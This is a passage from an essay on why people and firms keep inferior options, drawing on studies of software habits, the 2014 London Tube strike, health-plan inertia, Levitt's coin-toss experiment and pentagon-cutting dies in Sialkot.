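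The effort of switching methods explains less about the chess players. They had already decided to search and had found no shorter solution to compare with the smothered mate. Looking at squares that mattered for a different mate would not obviously have taken more effort than looking again at the squares for the mate they knew.

### Preferring the slower procedure

Experienced computer users often do something slowly even though they know a faster way. Fu and Gray (2004), in *Resolving the paradox of the active user*, examined three very different data sets to find out what the slower procedures had in common. They found that people tended to prefer procedures that they had practised a lot and could use for many purposes. These procedures also gave quick feedback, with each action visibly changing the screen and suggesting what to do next.

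For example, a woman may want to turn forty headings in a document blue. She knows how to change the style that controls all of them, but she has to find the right menu and think about what else will change. She can also select one heading, click on blue, see it turn blue and go on to the next. If changing the style takes 60 seconds and changing each heading takes 5, she will spend 200 seconds instead of 60 if she changes them one at a time.

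Fu and Gray argue that people in this position usually make a series of small choices rather than a single choice between two whole procedures, and that the familiar action is easier at each one. The woman's next heading always takes 5 seconds, while the style takes 60, so she may never compare the 200 seconds for all the headings with the 60 for the style. She resembles the pizza eater, who does badly because she accepts one swap at a time without looking at the complete plan.

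The other explanations don't fit her well. She knows the shorter method and has used it before, and nobody has forbidden it. Her attention may be on the next heading, but she could switch without discovering anything new. A trained typist who goes back to watching the keys makes a similar choice, since looking confirms each keystroke even if it slows the typing.

Whether this makes her incoherent depends on what she has recognised. She may know that styles are generally quicker without having considered whether they would be quicker for this document. In that case she is coherent under the revision definition for the same reason as the chess players, though a moment's thought would change her mind. If she has considered this and still works through the headings one by one, she may care more about avoiding mental effort than about saving two minutes.

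We could check this by describing both methods to her before she starts, with the time and concentration each takes, and asking which she would rather use for all forty headings. If she chooses to change them one at a time, the slower method serves her goals better than it seemed to. If she chooses the style but then changes the headings by hand, without having learned anything new or changed her mind, she has failed to switch to a strategy she recognised as better.

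## Why do people and organisations stay with worse options?

The woman with the forty headings already knows that her other method works. Often people don't know whether an alternative is better, and finding out takes time or effort, so it can be sensible to stay with what they have.

Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 40 minutes. She has never tried another route, which she thinks is equally likely to take 30 minutes or 60. That is 45 minutes on average, so trying it once costs her 5 minutes in expectation. If it takes 30 minutes, she can use it from then on and save 10 minutes a day. If it takes 60, she goes back to her old route. Her expected saving on each later day is therefore

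1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5 minutes.

If n days remain, including the day of the trial, trying the new route pays if

5(n − 1) > 5,

which means that more than two days must remain.

The new route is worth trying even though it is slower on average, because she can abandon it. For the same reason, a more uncertain route can be more attractive. If the new route took either 20 or 70 minutes, the average would still be 45, but she would expect to save 10 minutes on each later day.

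She may also face a switching cost, which is whatever she has to spend to change over. Suppose she would need an hour to exchange her season ticket before she could use the new route regularly. If the trial goes well, switching is worthwhile only if more than six days remain after it. She has only a one-in-two chance of getting that far, so the trial itself pays if

1/2 × (10(n − 1) − 60) > 5,

which means that more than eight days must remain.

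Thinking takes time too. Suppose she knows of no other route and would need an hour with a map to look for one. If she has a one-in-ten chance of finding a route that saves 2 minutes a day, the search saves her 0.2 minutes a day on average, and she needs 300 days to recover the hour. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people "satisfice", meaning they stop searching once they have something good enough. William Baumol and Richard Quandt showed in 1964 that this can be rational when making a decision uses time or other resources. The best choice given those demands may differ from the one a person would make if thinking required no resources.

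Staying is a mistake if the expected gain from trying something else exceeds everything a person would lose by switching. We usually can't see what one person expected or what she would have lost. But if people in general stay only when it is sensible, a large group forced to try something new should lose more, on average, than they gain.

### Forced onto another route

During a strike on the London Underground in February 2014, 171 of the 270 stations closed for at least part of two working days. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who commuted every weekday morning for four weeks, and compared those who changed their usual journey during the strike with those who did not.

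Most people went back to their old route when the stations reopened. But among commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, those who departed from it during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have changed their journey by the last working day in the data. One commuter, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two starting stations for a while and settled on Elverson Road.

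People who changed their usual journey may have been more willing to change anyway. When the researchers instead compared commuters whose usual station had closed with all other commuters, the difference fell to 2.6 points. That figure is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group would have had to change trains at a closed station. The records end about a week after the strike, so we don't know how many people kept their new routes permanently.

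Whether commuters were wrong not to look for a better route earlier depends on the average gain from looking, including for those who found nothing. The journeys of people who had tried something new became about 20 seconds shorter each way relative to other commuters' journeys, or 40 seconds a day. On strike days their journeys had taken 4.5 minutes longer each way, or 9 minutes a day. A one-day trial would therefore make up the time it lost after 14 working days, and a trial on a normal day would presumably lose less time.

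Larcom and colleagues calculate that saving 40 seconds a day for four years would be worth about £380. A commuter would be right to refuse the trial only if one day of it cost her more than that. The time saved adds up to only about 11 hours, so they value it generously, at roughly £35 an hour. But even at £10 an hour, the trial would be worth about £110, which is a lot for one inconvenient day.

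The 40-second gain is less certain. More than half of it comes from the comparison group, whose journeys became 0.7% longer after the strike. Journeys became only 0.5% shorter for the people who had tried something new. If whatever slowed the comparison group didn't affect them, the true gain was less than 20 seconds. Even then, the time saved would make up for the time lost in a one-day trial within about six weeks.

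Many commuters seem not to have known that faster routes existed. The strike changed behaviour more in places where the Underground map misrepresents distances. For example, the map makes it hard to see that Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, and many people take the train between them. In the published version of their article, Larcom and colleagues conclude that search costs alone are unlikely to explain why people stayed with slower routes. In the earlier version, they suggest that people underestimate the value of experimenting.

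Someone with that mistaken belief can still act sensibly given what she believes. Suppose the commuter with the 40-minute route thinks that the other one has only a 1% chance of taking 30 minutes, and will otherwise take 60. In expectation, trying it adds 19.7 minutes to her commute that day and saves 0.1 minutes on each later day, so she would need 197 later days to make up the lost time. She is coherent under the revision definition as long as she switches when she finds a better route.

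Researchers have since studied larger disruptions. Laura Ketter, Todd Morris and Lizi Yu cite *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* in a 2025 paper on COVID-19 lockdowns and the persistence of working from home. Lockdowns are harder to interpret than a two-day strike because they can change the alternative as well as force people to try it. Working from home may improve once colleagues have learned to hold meetings online, so someone who continues to do it may still have been right to go to the office before the lockdown.

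### Staying in last year's health plan

Economists call it inertia when people stay with their current option although a better one is available. Health insurance is a good place to study it because an employee who does nothing may stay in last year's plan by default while its price changes. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) studied a large firm that had made a major change to its insurance.

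LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) describes a comparison of two groups of employees at a firm in a year when the premium for comprehensive insurance rose. Employees who joined that year had to choose a plan for the first time. Many of those who had joined a year earlier already had comprehensive insurance and would keep it unless they acted. Each group had about 1,500 people, and the two were almost identical demographically. The new employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance than the earlier group was to keep it, which suggests that many in the earlier group had a plan they would no longer have picked.

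Handel then used a model that accounted for people's health risks and dislike of risk to estimate that they lost an average of $2,032 a year by not switching. This estimate depends on the model, unlike the difference between the two groups.

*Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2011) is the earlier version of the article, and its "switching costs" became "inertia" in the published title. The two terms suggest different explanations for the same behaviour. If people stayed because changing plans was too much trouble, avoiding the trouble must have been worth about $2,000 to them, or about $1,000 an hour for someone who would need two hours to compare the plans and fill in a form. It seems more likely that many employees never looked at the alternatives or didn't realise how much they could save.

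Another kind of study doesn't need to estimate anyone's attitude to risk. Suppose two health plans differ only in their premiums and their deductibles, the amount a patient must pay before the insurer starts to contribute. The first has a $1,000 deductible, and the second has a $500 deductible but costs $600 more in premiums. A healthy employee would lose $600 by choosing the second plan, and a very sick one would lose $100. The second plan is financially dominated, because it costs more whatever happens.

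In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered many health insurance plans. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending came to about 24% of their premiums. Most also failed to move to a better plan the following year. The researchers then gave other people hypothetical choices to find out why. Poor understanding of insurance explained the results better than the length of the menu or an informed wish to avoid high deductibles.

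Like the chess players who missed the shorter mate, these employees may have been coherent under the revision definition. But they would do badly on Gilboa and Schmeidler's test if a few lines of arithmetic made them want to change their choice.

Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominates the low-deductible plan at roughly half of the firms they studied. Choosing the high-deductible plan typically saves more than $500 a year, often without additional financial risk. They suggest that this can happen when employers pass on the difference in average cost between the two plans. If the low-deductible plan attracts sicker people, it will cost more per member, and its premium may rise by more than the extra cover could ever be worth.

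### When one person's inertia helps another

Employees as a group might be worse off if everyone stopped losing money through inertia. Suppose a comprehensive plan has two members, one whose care costs $2,000 a year and one whose care costs $8,000, and each pays the average of $5,000. If the healthier member moves to a cheaper plan, the other must pay $8,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Generous insurance attracts people who expect to need it, which raises its price and drives healthier people away.

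Handel considered a policy that gives people information to help them switch plans. The policy makes them better off if premiums stay fixed, but it doubles the existing loss from adverse selection if premiums adjust to reflect who has joined each plan. Each employee can be right to switch even though the group would have done better if nobody had switched, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Handel's result depends on the market. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* studies California's public insurance exchange, where four insurers dominate and risk adjustment limits adverse selection. Inertia also reduced adverse selection there, but it gave insurers more power to charge high prices. Eliminating it would reduce average premiums by 13.2% and leave each person better off by an estimated $902 a year. The gain would be much smaller without the insurers' market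 power or without risk adjustment.

### Deciding by the toss of a coin

Commuters can compare their options in minutes and employees in dollars, but people deciding whether to leave a spouse have no such measure. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) asked people who were undecided about a change to let a virtual coin help them. Some were considering major changes, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, while others were considering minor ones, such as changing their hair colour (NBER, *To Change, or Not to Change?*, 2016).

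For important decisions, people whose coin toss came up "change" were more likely to make a change than those whose toss came up "stay". Six months later, the first group was also happier and more satisfied with their decision.

The coin matters because people who choose to change may differ from those who don't. Someone might leave her job because she has a better offer, and would have been happier than most people anyway. So, as Levitt points out, a link between change and happiness need not mean that one caused the other. The coin divides people at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of those told to change and 50% of those told to stay end up changing, and that the first group is on average 0.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the coin affects happiness only through what people do, the extra 10% who changed must account for the whole difference, so changing made them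 2 points happier on average.

Undecided people are especially useful for this test. If people judge well when to change, those who are undecided should do about equally well whether or not they change. If the undecided do better after changing, people are requiring too strong a reason to change. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

However, he recruited participants through his own website, and they were willing to use a coin toss to help them decide about their marriage or career. His results may not apply to people who would never leave such a decision to chance, or to people who are content where they are. A happily married person, for example, would probably not benefit from divorcing.

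The participants also reported their own happiness. Someone who has left a job may want to believe it was the right decision, and may say so in a survey. People who stayed may justify their choice too, but the tendency may be stronger in people who have done something drastic. People whose change went badly may also have been less willing to answer.

A comparison after six months also leaves out some of what people care about. It doesn't count the worst of the upheaval of moving out, which is over by then, or money problems that start in the second year. It also doesn't count how the change affected the person's children. Someone who stayed because of these things could be less happy and still have followed her own goals.

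### A better way to cut pentagons

Firms can also be slow to adopt improvements. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) studied how this happens by inventing an improvement and giving it away.

The researchers worked in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan with 135 firms making footballs. Most of the balls combine 20 hexagons with 12 pentagons. A worker called a cutter places a metal die on a sheet of artificial leather, and a press stamps out two panels at a time. Hexagons fit together without gaps but pentagons don't, so cutters wasted 20 to 24% of each sheet when they cut pentagons. One researcher saw a different arrangement in an online video of a Chinese factory, and he and an architect designed a die for it. They later learned that it was the densest arrangement of regular pentagons known to mathematicians.

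Cutters got about 250 pentagons from a sheet with the old die and at least 272 with the new one. For a typical firm, the material saved was worth about 1% of total costs. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the firm paid cutters for all the extra time, total costs would rise by only about 0.15%. The net saving was significant because profit margins were only about 8%. The median firm would save about $413 a month after paying for the extra time, and could recover the full cost of adoption in 43 days.

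In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms and showed their cutters how to use it. They gave 18 other firms $300 in cash, and 79 got nothing. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the firms that got nothing, among the largest in the city, had also adopted the die and bought 32 of them.

The researchers asked 18 firms that had received the die why they weren't using it. Ten said the main reason was that the cutters were unwilling.

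The cutters had a good reason, because more than 90% of the firms paid them by the piece and the new die was slower. In later tests, they took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds to cut a sheet with the new die and about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. If a cutter spends a third of his time on pentagons, he would produce and earn about 8% less per hour with the new die. Before trying it, he might have feared an even larger loss. The owner would keep all the savings on leather. The large firm that bought 32 dies was an exception, because it paid its workers a monthly salary with a performance bonus.

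Some cutters misled their employers. One owner thought the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately told the researchers that he could get 10 to 12 extra, but when the owner asked, he said "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner then asked to watch him cut a sheet, and the cutter got 275 pentagons from it. The firm later adopted the die.

### Why would an owner listen?

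An owner who knows how his cutters are paid should suspect that they have a motive to reject a slower die. Atkin and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why it can still make sense to follow the cutters' advice. In the model, a new die is useless, thrifty or fast. A useless die slows the work and saves no leather. A thrifty die slows the work but saves enough leather to be worthwhile. A fast die speeds up the work and uses the same amount of leather. Only the cutter can tell which type it is.

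The following numbers are invented. Suppose 60% of new dies are useless and would cost the owner 5 units, 10% are thrifty and would gain him 2, and 30% are fast and would gain him 5. If he adopted every die, he would expect

0.6 × (−5) + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = −1.3.

A cutter paid by the piece recommends only the fast dies. If the owner follows that advice, he expects 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. This is the best he can do without more information, but he will miss every thrifty die.

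The history of the industry fits this account. In 1994, firms in Sialkot began to replace a die that cut one pentagon with one that cut two at once. The new die was faster and apparently wasted no more leather, so owners and cutters both gained. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

The owner could also solve the problem by promising to pay more per piece if a new die turns out to save leather, but almost none did. Of 24 firms, 10 didn't change their head cutter's pay at all over 13 months in which prices rose by 8.4%. When the researchers asked 18 owners why they had not offered extra pay for using the die, six said workers would expect more incentives in future. Others thought workers would see the extra pay as unfair, or had never considered offering it. Cutters mostly felt it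 wasn't their place to suggest a new payment scheme.

Atkin and colleagues think most owners knew they could change the contract but didn't expect useful inventions often enough to make changing it worthwhile. They admit they can't easily distinguish this from owners not having thought of changing it. If their explanation is right, even the contract that prevented the firm from improving may have been reasonable when the owner chose it.

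### A month's pay

In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making footballs. They reminded every firm of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. In 15 of the firms, they also explained to the owner why his workers might resist. They then offered $150 to a cutter and $120 to a printer, who would have to adapt to the new layout of the pentagons. Each sum was about a month's earnings. To get the full amount, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the new die or print its panels.

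| | Firms offered the payment | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the group | 15 | 16 |
| Had not yet adopted the die | 13 | 13 |
| Adopted it within six months | 5 | 0 |
| Adopted it in the following six months | 0 | 1 |

Only 8 of the 13 firms in the first group that had not yet adopted the die accepted the offer, and more than half of those 8 later adopted it. The groups were small, but no other assignment of the same firms to the groups would have produced a larger effect after six months.

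Atkin and colleagues considered whether they had simply made the die cheaper to adopt. They added what they had paid to the other known costs, for a total of $428. For that sum to explain why firms had refused the die, nearly all of them would have had to face interest rates above 13% a month, but firms reported rates of 9 to 25% a year. The researchers also doubt that the experiment worked only by drawing owners' attention to the die. However, they can't fully separate the effect of the payment from that of the explanation they gave with it, because the other owners received only the reminder and the offer of a demonstration.

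The payment worked by changing the cutter's incentives, but it also informed the owner, because a cutter who wanted the money had to show the owner what the die could do. One cutter refused because he expected the owner to keep the savings from the extra panels and thought $150 was not worth the trouble that would follow.

Everyone in such a firm can be acting sensibly. The cutter protects his wages, and the owner follows advice that is usually worth following. But the firm wastes leather every day, even though the savings from using the die would be enough to compensate the cutter several times over. David and John faced a similar problem when they needed a contract to give up their vetoes over pizza, but they both knew there was something to gain. Here the owner decides whether to use the die without knowing what it can do, although the cutter knows.

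Whether the firm has recognised a better strategy therefore depends on whose knowledge we count. If we count only the owner's, the firm hasn't recognised one, and it is coherent under the revision definition, like a commuter who has never tried the faster route. If we count anything that a member knows, the firm recognises the better strategy and fails to adopt it. The first reading seems more natural, because a cutter's private knowledge can't guide the firm while he has a reason to hide it.

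### Ignorance, cost or conflict

One way to learn why people stay with a worse option is to see what makes them switch. If they don't know about a better one, showing it to them should be enough. This fits the commuters who kept their new routes, and probably most of the employees in dominated health plans. But those employees could already see the premiums and deductibles, so the information also has to be understandable.

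The effort of switching is the best explanation when people know about the better option, would gain little from it and would switch if it took less effort. The commuter who needs an hour to exchange her season ticket and has five days left is a clear case. The employees Handel studied are harder to classify. An employer could tell one group exactly how much each person would save, and offer to complete the paperwork for another group, whichever plans they choose, without mentioning savings. If only the first group switched, ignorance would be the better explanation. If only the second group switched, the effort of switching would be.

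In Sialkot, a reminder and an offer of another demonstration persuaded none of the 13 comparison firms within six months, whereas paying the workers led several firms to change their practices. The owners also lacked information, but often because of the conflict, since the people who could have told them had a reason not to.

Levitt's participants don't fit easily into any of these groups. The coin toss gave them no information about their job or marriage and didn't make leaving any easier, yet it affected what they did. It may have settled a disagreement between parts of the person. Another possible explanation, which doesn't require subagents, is that the toss ended the deliberation of someone who saw no difference between the two options.
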